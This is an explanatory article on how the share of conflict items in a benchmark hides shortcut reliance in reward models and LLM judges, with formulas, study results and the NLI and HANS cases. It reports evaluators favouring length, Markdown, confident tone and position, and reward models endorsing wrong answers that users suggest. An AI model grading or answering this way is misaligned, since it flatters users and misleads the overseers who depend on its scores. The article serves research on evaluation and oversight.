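# Benchmark mixtures that hide shortcut reliance in AI evaluators and reward models

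## How evaluators are tested and what a shortcut is

An AI evaluator is a model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems. Developers use evaluators when human graders would be too slow or too expensive. Evaluators pick the best of several answers, supply the training signal for a chatbot, rank systems against one another, and monitor systems already in use. They have their own benchmarks, which usually report a single accuracy figure over all items, called headline accuracy. This figure can mislead because an evaluator that follows a surface rule, such as "prefer the longer answer", will score well if the rule gives the right label on most items. Headline accuracy does not distinguish such an evaluator from one that responds to the content.

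### Reward models and judges

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Its developers train it on preference pairs, meaning two responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or an automatic check has marked as the better ("chosen") and the other as the worse ("rejected"). Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

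$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The model can lower its training error by using any feature of the text that helps predict the choice, because the objective does not include the reason for it.

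The policy is the model whose outputs the evaluator scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy toward responses that score highly. In best-of-n selection, the policy does not change. It produces n responses, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers also use reward models to filter training data.

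A judge is a general language model prompted in ordinary words to grade a response or choose between two. The practice goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which also gave early definitions of several judge biases. People now use judges for large-scale benchmarking and continuous monitoring. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either take judges' verdicts as ground truth or adjust them with rules of thumb. Researchers also use judges to study oversight, for instance in debate experiments where language models argue for competing answers and a judge decides which to accept.

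### How a benchmark scores them

The standard test item is a prompt with one correct and one incorrect response. *RewardBench* (2024) counts the item as a success when the correct response gets the higher score, so random guessing earns 50 percent. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, write the same rule as a formula:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\, r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r) \,\right]$$

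Here $D$ is the set of items, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is therefore the share of pairs in which the correct response gets the higher score. A tie counts as an error. The size of the margin does not matter, so a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 5.

A judge in a pairwise test receives both responses at once, labelled A and B, and succeeds if it picks the correct one. The order of the responses therefore matters, whereas it does not for a reward model that scores each response separately. RewardBench lists the correct response first in every pair, so a judge that always answered "A" would get a perfect score. For this reason, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, shuffled the order before running 21 judges on the benchmark.

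RewardBench 2 pairs one correct response with three wrong ones, which lowers the score expected from guessing to 25 percent, and it ranks reward models and judges in the same table. Whatever the format, the published score is normally an average over sections, and section scores can differ widely. One 7-billion-parameter reward model in the RewardBench table scores 76.9 overall, with 97.8 on the chat section and 50.7, about the level of a coin flip, on the section of harder chat items.

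### A shortcut at work

Liu and colleagues open their paper with an example in which a reward model (URM-LLaMa-3-8B) scores three answers to a question about what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which explains the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, scores 4.48. The second answer is identical except that it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong, and it scores 4.47. The third repeats the error, adds a closing clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics", and scores 4.66.

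On a benchmark, the first answer against the second would count as a success, by a hundredth of a point, and the first against the third as a failure. The second and third answers make the same error, but the third, which has an extra clause, scores 0.19 higher. That is nineteen times the margin by which the correct answer beat the second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length. One example cannot establish that, since the clause also adds a little substance, but the result is what one would expect from a model that favours longer text.

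The general term for such a rule is a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under more challenging test conditions. Their best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass and misses cows on a beach, because grass had been a good enough predictor of "cow" in the training pictures. As long as the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, accuracy cannot tell the grass rule from the cow rule. For evaluators, a shortcut is a surface rule that often gives the correct label but does not track what the label is meant to measure. Researchers have found at least six:

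- Length. The evaluator favours the longer response or, in several newer reward models whose developers had tried to remove that preference, the shorter one.
- Formatting. Markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) raises a response's standing when the content is the same.
- Confident tone. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, and the accuracy of five reward models fell by 22.6 percent on average.
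- Agreement with the user. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the same five models endorsed it in about 24 to 63 percent of cases, counting only questions they had got right without the suggestion.
- Position. Some judges lean toward whichever response comes first or second, and reward models show a similar lean when the options stand in a list.
- Familiar model style. Reward models score text somewhat higher or lower according to how typical it is of a particular language model, with correlations that average around 0.1 and reach 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models.

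The strength of these shortcuts varies by evaluator, and some have weakened. Norman and colleagues measured position bias as how far the win rate of the response in slot A is from one half. Across judges released up to spring 2026, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Asking a judge the same question twice does not reveal position bias, because a judge that follows a fixed rule will repeat its answer. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were both highly consistent from run to run, yet both had a position bias above 0.10.

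Formatting has had less attention than position and may matter more. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. He scored each judge by the share of verdicts for the Markdown version minus the share against it. Four judges scored between +0.40 and +0.76, and GPT-4o scored +0.10. Markdown may simply be easier to read, so he had two people label a small sample of 30 pairs. They chose Markdown 57 percent of the time on average, well below the 73 to 97 percent for those four judges.

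The two studies seem to contradict each other on length. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their judges, with correlations of about 0.01 or less. Soumik found a clear preference for longer responses in three of his five judges and a mild preference for shorter ones in Claude Sonnet 4. Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, which had a correlation of 0.001 in the first and a bias score of +0.44 in the second. The likely reason is the choice of pairs. Norman and colleagues used the ordinary answers in MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human preference labels, where differences in quality can settle most verdicts. Soumik used pairs in which one response was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long, so the two differed in little besides length. A judge can rely on length in pairs like these but rarely do so when the responses differ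 in quality. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges that handle images as well as text are also vulnerable to verbosity, more than to position, and tend to give their own outputs higher scores.

Length also distorted an oversight experiment. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the researchers told debaters to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo judged them. The debaters' ratings rose with the word count, and longer arguments beat shorter, more truthful ones.

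### Why models learn shortcuts

The preference data already favor longer responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the longer response was the chosen one in three open datasets. It was chosen in 55.7 percent of pairs in WebGPT, where people compared long answers to questions, 59.6 percent in a set of StackExchange answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1 percent in RLCD, a set of machine-generated dialogues. These figures are the source of the 56 to 63 percent range that Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) cite for open preference datasets in *Patterning in Practice*.

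Reward models amplify this mild tilt toward longer responses. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset and had it score sets of eight responses to the same prompt, the scores correlated with length at 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for StackExchange and 0.67 for RLCD. A two-way rule that agrees with a balanced two-way label 56 to 63 percent of the time correlates with it at only about 0.11 to 0.26. The gap is wide, though the comparison is loose because noise in preference labels lowers correlations.

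WebGPT favors longer responses the least of the datasets, yet it produced the reward model most tied to length, so this imbalance in the data cannot be the whole explanation. The model also seems to have learned length because the other differences between responses were too hard to learn. Singhal and colleagues found that, throughout training, the model scored the two responses in most pairs similarly. The pairs it did separate strongly were mostly ones where the length rule held, and its confident mistakes overwhelmingly came from following that rule.

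Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, had isolated the same effect in image classification. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the digit in almost all training images, then tested on images where colour and digit were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit was 50.3 percent accurate, against 96.4 percent for one trained on images without the colour cue. When the network had to name the colour instead, and the digit was the cue, accuracy barely fell (99.97 against 100 percent). Colour is easier to learn than shape, and a cue did harm only when it was easier to learn than the real task.

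This also helps explain why balancing the data doesn't reliably fix the problem. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until longer responses were chosen and rejected equally often. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, it disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites work that traces reliance on a surface feature to the data's average tilt toward that feature and to the feature's correlation with the things that matter. Balancing most directly addresses the tilt.

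### Aligned, conflict and neutral items

A named shortcut divides a benchmark's items into three types. It gives the correct label on aligned items, the wrong label on conflict items, and no label on neutral items. For example, a rule that prefers the longer response gives no label when both are equally long. The first two terms follow Nam and colleagues' "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" samples. Pairwise comparisons need the third because a rule that compares two responses can result in a tie.

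Whether an item is aligned, neutral or conflict depends on the shortcut and how it is measured. In the Schrödinger example, pairing the correct answer with the longer wrong one gives a conflict item for length but a neutral item for Markdown, since neither answer has any. The correct answer and its one-word corruption have the same number of words, so that pair is neutral for length in words. But it is aligned for length in characters, because "superposition" is one letter longer than "entanglement". In RewardBench's original order, every item is aligned for the rule "pick the first response". Shuffling the order of the responses within each pair turns about half of the items into conflict items without changing the responses themselves.

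A right verdict on an aligned item is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator used the intended judgement, because the shortcut would have led to the same answer. The two lead to different answers only on a conflict item. RM-Bench uses this contrast to test for reliance on two shortcuts, length and Markdown.

Items can be sorted this way even when the surface feature is relevant to quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges in its limitations section that people often prefer a fuller answer and sometimes ask for one. Soumik included 25 pairs in which the shorter response was a truncated copy of the longer, and all five judges correctly chose the complete version at least 88 percent of the time. Removing all correlation between an evaluator's scores and length would probably make the evaluator worse.

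In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) allow for this by defining a feature as spurious if expected true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and the response's other measured features are fixed. The definition is relative to a particular distribution of prompts and responses, and they point out that preference data alone cannot fully determine which features meet it. Fein and colleagues use a more practical standard for length. A reward model's scores may vary with length, but padding a correct answer should not make the model score an incorrect one higher, or the reverse.

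## How the share of conflict items sets the headline score

Headline accuracy is an average over all items, so it depends on the mix of items as well as on the evaluator. Let $c$ be the conflict share and $n$ the share of neutral items. Then

$$A = (1-c-n)\,A_{\text{aligned}} + c\,A_{\text{conflict}} + n\,A_{\text{neutral}}$$

Neutral items lengthen the algebra without changing the argument, so it is easier to leave them out at first. With $n = 0$, and $G$ for the shortcut gap,

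$$A = (1-c)\,A_{\text{aligned}} + c\,A_{\text{conflict}} = A_{\text{aligned}} - cG$$

An evaluator whose accuracy is 60 points lower on conflict items than on other items loses 6 points of headline accuracy when the share of conflict items rises from 10 to 20 percent, even though the evaluator hasn't changed.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of split to judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. The shortcut is to choose the more informative answer, the one that adds more explanation, facts or examples. GPT-4o identified the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. In one benchmark, MLLM-as-a-Judge, human annotators had preferred the other answer in 32 percent of the pairs, so $c$ is 0.32. The shortcut gap was 59.0 points for GPT-4o, 52.9 for Llama 3.2 Vision 90B and 40.6 for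 Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet all three scored above 65 percent overall. When the researchers removed aligned pairs until the two types were equally common, accuracy fell to around 55 percent. For GPT-4o, the formula gives about the same figure, since 66.45 minus 0.18 × 59.0 is 55.8.

Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's score as a judge by only one point on the original mixture. GPT-4o's gap may be somewhat inflated because GPT-4o also decided which answers counted as informative, but Llama's gap is nearly as large.

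### A model with two quantities

The mixture formula holds whatever causes the gap. To connect the gap to reliance on the shortcut takes a model, and a very simple one will do. Suppose that on each item the evaluator follows the shortcut with probability $s$. Otherwise it judges the substance, and it is right with probability $k$. On a conflict item, following the shortcut always gives the wrong answer, so

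$$A_{\text{aligned}} = s + (1-s)k \qquad\qquad A_{\text{conflict}} = (1-s)k$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that the shortcut gap equals $s$. Putting both into the mixture formula gives

$$A = (1-s)k + s(1-c) = k + s\,(1-c-k)$$

Psychologists have used this algebra for decades. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, traces it to Larry Jacoby's 1991 "process dissociation procedure". Jacoby designed it to separate deliberate from automatic influences on memory. He compared a condition in which both influences led to the same response with one in which they led to different responses, and estimated one influence from the difference. Lindsay and Jacoby then applied the procedure to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. Reading the word corresponds to $s$ and naming the colour to $k$.

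One of their results bears on how far $s$ can be treated as fixed. The estimate for word reading was 0.56 when word and colour matched on most trials and 0.30 when they mostly clashed, while the estimate for colour naming hardly changed (0.84 and 0.88). People adapt to the mixture as they go. An evaluator that scores each item separately cannot do that during a test, so its $s$ should stay the same when a benchmark builder adds more conflict items of the same kind. Training on a different mixture could well change it.

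### What the headline score can hide

The shortcut alone has accuracy $1-c$. By the last formula, relying on it raises the headline score whenever $1-c$ exceeds $k$, the accuracy of the evaluator's own judgement. If $c = 0.10$ and $k = 0.80$, an evaluator that never uses the shortcut scores 80 percent, one that uses it half the time scores 85 percent, and one that always uses it scores 90 percent. A developer who selects the highest scorer would therefore choose the evaluator that ignores the content.

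When $k$ equals $1-c$, the bracket is zero and the score carries no information about $s$ at all. With $c = 0.10$ and $k = 0.90$:

| Reliance on the shortcut (s) | Aligned accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Headline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 92.5 | 67.5 | 90 |
| 0.50 | 95 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.75 | 97.5 | 22.5 | 90 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

Scores of this size are common among good evaluators. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the top reward models score 94 percent on RewardBench and 84 percent on RewardBench 2. These are headline scores, so we can't infer $k$ from them for any of these models.

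Results close to those in this table have occurred in practice. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of a classifier built on the language model BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test set. But on sentence pairs that share their words but where the second sentence does not follow, so that a rule based on word overlap fails, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent. On pairs that only swap subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer", "the lawyer visited the doctor"), it ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

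This problem is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The paper contrasts this with structural failure, where using the shortcut improves performance on the data, so every well-trained model should show the same defect. In the simple model, structural failure corresponds roughly to $1-c > k$, where reliance on the shortcut raises the score, and underspecification to $1-c \approx k$, where reliance barely changes it. As evidence of underspecification, the paper shows that models differing only in random seed behave differently under stress tests. It repeated the BERT experiment with five separately pretrained copies and 20 training runs on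 each. Accuracy on the standard set stayed within about a point, and its rank correlation with accuracy on the harder set was 0.07 (confidence interval −0.14 to 0.27), so picking the best model on the standard set was close to picking at random for the harder one.

Reward models show a similar pattern. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. The standard deviation of test accuracy was only 0.3 to 1.2 points. But in summarisation and dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining seeds chose different winners in best-of-16 selection more than half the time. Ties in quality probably don't explain all of the disagreement, because reward models from other pretraining seeds gave the winners clearly lower scores than the model that had picked them. The experiment doesn't identify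 which features of the text caused the disagreement, so it is evidence of underspecification in general, not of any particular shortcut.

### How rankings reverse

The ranking of evaluators on a leaderboard also depends on $c$. Suppose evaluator X is 98 percent accurate on aligned items and 30 percent on conflict items, while Y is 88 and 80 percent accurate. X leads by 91.2 to 87.2 at $c = 0.10$, but Y leads by 85.6 to 77.6 at $c = 0.30$. They tie at 86.7 when $98 - 68c = 88 - 8c$, which gives $c = 1/6$. In general, the crossing point is X's lead in aligned accuracy divided by the difference between the two shortcut gaps, here 10/60. If it falls between 0 and 1, the mixture determines which evaluator scores higher.

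Solving the model for $k$ gives about 0.94 for X and 0.87 for Y, so X judges substance more accurately than Y when it does so, but it does so on only 32 percent of items. Zou and colleagues' judges may be similar. When the researchers asked a judge the question about the image directly, it often gave the answer that the annotators had preferred and noticed the error in the other one. When acting as a judge, it then chose the answer with the error.

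### Too few conflict items to measure

A low conflict share makes conflict accuracy hard to estimate. A benchmark of 1,000 items with $c = 0.05$ contains only 50 conflict items. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $N$ items is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, so an accuracy of 50 percent on those 50 items has a standard error of about 7 points and a 95 percent interval of about 36 to 64 percent. A headline accuracy of 90 percent on all 1,000 items has a standard error of just under 1 point. Reducing the standard error of the conflict accuracy to 2 points would require 625 conflict items, or 12,500 items in all at the same mixture.

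Even these error bars are slightly too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks of up to 100 items and found that the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy less often than they should, 92.5 percent of the time at 100 items. The usual interval also has zero width when a model gets every item wrong, which can easily happen on a small conflict set. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson score interval, a standard alternative for proportions. For an evaluator that fails all 50 conflict items, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 7 percent.

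Templates cause a bigger problem, because all of these formulas treat errors on different items as independent. Researchers often generate conflict items by filling words into a handful of sentence templates, and an evaluator that gets one item wrong will probably get others from the same template wrong too. For *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020), Zhou, Nie and colleagues trained several language models ten times each and measured how much accuracy varied between runs. After adjusting for test set size, they found that the spread on a set of numerical reasoning items was up to 27 times the spread on a standard set, and they traced most of it to correlation between items. Their figure describes variation between training runs, but correlated items also increase the sampling error for a single evaluator. If the 50 conflict items came from five templates, with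 a correlation of 0.5 between errors within a template, the standard error would rise from 7 points to about 17.

Shuffling the "aligned" and "conflict" labels among items is a simple way to check whether variation within a small group is more than noise. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers of skin conditions that differed only in random starting weights, and found that their accuracies varied more within some skin types than overall. They then shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured how much accuracy varied within the resulting random groups. Chance could easily account for the variation in one skin type, with 437 images ($p = 0.29$), but was a less likely explanation for another, with 798 images ($p = 0.03$).

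*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a study of medical imaging, points out that retraining the same model with a new seed can produce a statistically significant difference. A claim that one training method produces less shortcut reliance than another should therefore rest on several runs of each, to account for seed variation as well as sampling error. Someone choosing between two finished reward models needs to account only for sampling error.

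### When conflict items are also harder

The step from gap to reliance assumes that $k$ is the same on both types of item. It may not be. A long wrong answer can contain more plausible detail to check than a short wrong one, so length conflict items could be harder for any reader. Let $k_a$ and $k_c$ be the skill on aligned and conflict items. The gap becomes

$$G = s + (1-s)(k_a - k_c)$$

and it overstates $s$ whenever conflict items are harder. An evaluator that never uses the shortcut, with $k_a = 0.95$ and $k_c = 0.75$, has a gap of 20 points. Wrong labels can have a similar effect, since a mislabelled aligned item turns into an apparent conflict item.

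Neutral items provide a partial check. In the example, aligned accuracy is 95 percent and conflict accuracy is 75 percent. Under the simple model, these figures give $s = 0.20$ and $k = 0.94$. The evaluator should then score 94 percent on neutral items if it falls back on substance when the shortcut gives no answer, or 85 percent, halfway between its aligned and conflict accuracy, if it guesses. A result well outside that range means that the groups differ in difficulty or that the model is wrong in some other way. A result inside the range is less conclusive, because conflict items could be harder than both aligned and neutral items.

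Stroop researchers use neutral trials to divide the effect into two parts. *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception* defines interference as the difference between clashing and neutral trials, and facilitation as the difference between neutral and matching trials. For evaluators, the equivalents are how much a misleading shortcut lowers accuracy and how much a helpful one raises it. Balota warns that the split varies with the choice of neutral item, such as an unrelated word or a row of symbols. Using pairs of equal length as the neutral items for an evaluator carries the same risk, since these pairs may differ from other pairs in topic or difficulty.

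Measuring human accuracy helps show whether one group of items is simply harder, a question that neutral items leave open. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim et al., 2026) reports human accuracy on pictures that test whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture. In an older test set, people identified the shape 78 percent of the time and the texture 42 percent, so a classifier that did better on shape might simply have had the easier task. In the newer set, the human figures were 99 and 87 percent. To run the same check for evaluators, people who did not supply the labels would judge both groups of items. If they were equally accurate on both, difficulty would be a poor explanation of the evaluator's gap. A gap in human accuracy would be harder to interpret, because people also like long, well-formatted answers and may be using the shortcut themselves. Zou and colleagues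 could not use this check on their existing data because they treated the annotators' preferences as the correct labels, which makes the annotators' accuracy 100 percent in both groups by definition.

The most direct remedy is to move the cue and change nothing else. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for judges that must name the step where an error occurred. It takes the cases where the judge named the cued step, moves the cue while the error stays in place, and counts how often the judge's answer moves with it. Difficulty is then much less of a concern, since each item serves as its own comparison. The method can still miss some reliance, because a judge may get worse when the cue moves without following it to the new step, so the study also measures the change in accuracy.

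Another objection is that the model counts substance only if the evaluator doesn't follow the shortcut. It is just as plausible that the evaluator tries to judge the substance first and uses the shortcut when it can't. *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets* uses this second version for a task in which people see a face and then identify an object as a gun or a tool. If $d$ is the probability that substance settles the answer, then $d = A_{\text{aligned}} + A_{\text{conflict}} - 1$, which is 0.28 for evaluator X and 0.68 for evaluator Y above. The same four accuracies therefore make X the more skilled evaluator under the first version and Y the more skilled, by a wide margin, under the second. Under the second version, the gap also no longer equals $s$, and it can shrink because the evaluator got better at the task, with no change in what it does when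 it can't judge the substance. The aligned and conflict accuracies themselves don't depend on which version is right.

### Several shortcuts at once

Two shortcuts divide a benchmark into four cells, since each item can align or conflict with each shortcut. Three shortcuts make eight cells, or 27 if items can also be neutral. Headline accuracy is the average across all the cells, weighted by each cell's share of items. The informative cells shrink quickly as shortcuts are added. If each of three shortcuts fails on 5 percent of items, independently of the others, all three fail on only one item in 8,000.

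In practice, shortcuts are seldom independent of each other. Longer answers tend to be more informative, so splitting a benchmark by length also partly splits it by informativeness, and the gap measured for either one includes some reliance on the other. Zou and colleagues measured both gaps and found that the informativeness gap was larger in every judge. When they equalised answer lengths, the informativeness gap fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 60.2 to 36.7 for LLaVA-1.6-34B, an open model. They conclude that informativeness is the root cause of length bias. The figures show that length cannot account for the whole informativeness gap, but they don't show which bias causes the other.

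Separating correlated shortcuts requires cells where the shortcuts disagree. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) built their tests around such cells in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* They trained reading-comprehension models only on questions that three rules could all answer: look in the first sentence, look in the sentence most similar to the question, and look for the only name of the right type. Then they tested the models on questions where only one rule worked and on questions where none did. The models did best where only the first-sentence rule worked. They also did better where only one of the other two rules worked than where none did, so they had learned a mixture of rules. An evaluator may likewise have a separate $s$ for length, for Markdown and for tone, and splitting on length alone would attribute some of the effect of the other two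 to length.

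## Natural language inference and paraphrase tests

Some of the clearest evidence that an overall score can hide reliance on a shortcut comes from tests of language understanding. Researchers analyzed these tests in 2018 and 2019, before reward models and AI judges were widely used.

The main task was natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis must be true if the premise is (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). For the SNLI dataset, researchers gave crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. Its successor, MNLI, used the same procedure with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources. The 100 BERT classifiers in the previous section were trained on MNLI.

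### Answering without the premise

In natural language inference, the label is supposed to depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) checked this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67.0 percent of SNLI's test items, while always choosing the most common label would get 34.3 percent right. On MNLI, it scored about 53 percent, compared with 35 percent for the same baseline.

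Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test with a neural network on ten datasets. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, scoring 69.0 percent on SNLI and about 55 percent on MNLI. On another dataset it scored 86.6 percent, six points above the best result reported at the time.

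The cues came from the crowd workers' habits. Many workers wrote contradictions by adding a negation such as "nobody" or "never". They often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose or a cause, and entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Length was also a cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because the sample answers shown to SNLI workers included "There are animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick". Even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so the classifier must have combined many cues, and a test for any one of them would have missed most of the problem.

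Gururangan and colleagues then used their classifier to split each test set. Items it got right went into an "easy" subset and items it got wrong into a "hard" one. If the shortcut is "answer as the hypothesis-only classifier would", the easy items are aligned and the hard ones are conflict items. The conflict share is then 0.33 for SNLI and about 0.46 for MNLI. Three of the best models of the time did much worse on the hard items:

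| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI, all | MNLI, easy | MNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

The mixture formula reproduces these headline scores. For DIIN on SNLI, 0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7 gives 86.6.

These gaps of 21 to 30 points probably overstate the models' reliance on the cues. Mislabelled items tend to land in the hard subset, and some easy items are easy for a legitimate reason, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. A model that followed the classifier would have scored zero on the hard items, but these three scored 56 to 73 percent. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) cites later work which found that NLI models can do well without the premise but in practice still use it. A hypothesis-only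 score therefore measures how well a dataset can be solved without the premise, and finding out whether a model ignores the premise requires testing that model.

The hard subset also has cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a dataset builder removes every contradiction containing "no", the word will mostly appear in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model can learn to treat "no" as evidence against contradiction.

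### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started from the rules instead of the data. They named three rules that a model might follow and built a test around them, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). All three lead to the answer "entailment":

- Lexical overlap. The premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
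- Subsequence. The premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- Constituent. The premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

Each rule is a special case of the one above it, but the examples for a broader rule never fall under a narrower one. For each rule, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from every template, for a total of 10,000 per rule, half of them conflict items. They paired nouns and verbs plausibly to avoid hypotheses like "The book read the student", which a model could reject just for being absurd. Every verb appears in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MNLI's training data.

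"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, SPINN works from a parse tree, and BERT is the pretrained language model from the previous section. HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, so random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

| Model | MNLI | Overlap, aligned | Subsequence, aligned | Constituent, aligned | Overlap, conflict | Subsequence, conflict | Constituent, conflict |
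|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Accuracy was at least 93 percent in every case where the rule gave the right answer, and under 10 percent in nine of the twelve cases where it gave the wrong one. BERT averaged about 55 percent over all of HANS, which is close to chance.

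Difficulty does not explain this. McCoy and colleagues tested people on a sample of HANS items, and crowd workers were 76 percent accurate while three linguists were 97 percent accurate. The crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI, where earlier work had put crowd accuracy at 92 percent. But they did about equally well on items where the rules hold (75 percent) and items where the rules fail (77 percent). The crowd workers' HANS figures exclude 105 of the 200 workers, who had failed simple control questions.

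The size of HANS is a little misleading. Its 15,000 conflict items come from only 15 templates, so the results are best read as evidence about 15 constructions. BERT's score of 16 percent on overlap conflict items is an average that includes 39 percent on one template and 0 percent on two others, one of which swaps subject and object.

### Why MNLI did not reveal the problem

The researchers also counted how often each rule was right in MNLI's training set:

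| Rule | Supporting items | Contradicting items | Conflict share among items the rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 11% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 5% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 5% |

The counts are nested, so the lexical overlap row includes the other two. SNLI is similar. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8 percent of its entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of its other hypotheses. With equal numbers of each label, about 4 percent of the items the rule covers would conflict with it.

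Even the 261 contradicting items are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these correctly with a second shortcut, "a missing negation means contradiction", and still follow the rule elsewhere.

The rule applies to less than 1 percent of MNLI's 392,702 training items, and the 261 conflict items make up 0.07 percent. If the 9,815-item development set, which researchers use for testing, has the same proportions, it contains six or seven conflict items. A model that got all of them wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. The rule also can't have directly raised the models' MNLI scores much, because so few items are aligned with it. The models may have learned a looser tendency to associate shared words with entailment, which HANS then tested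 with extreme cases.

To test whether the training data were at fault, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples built on the HANS templates, equal to about 8 percent of MNLI. BERT then scored 100 percent on all six parts of HANS, but its MNLI accuracy only rose from 84.1 to 84.4 percent, so comparing the two versions on MNLI would have shown almost no difference.

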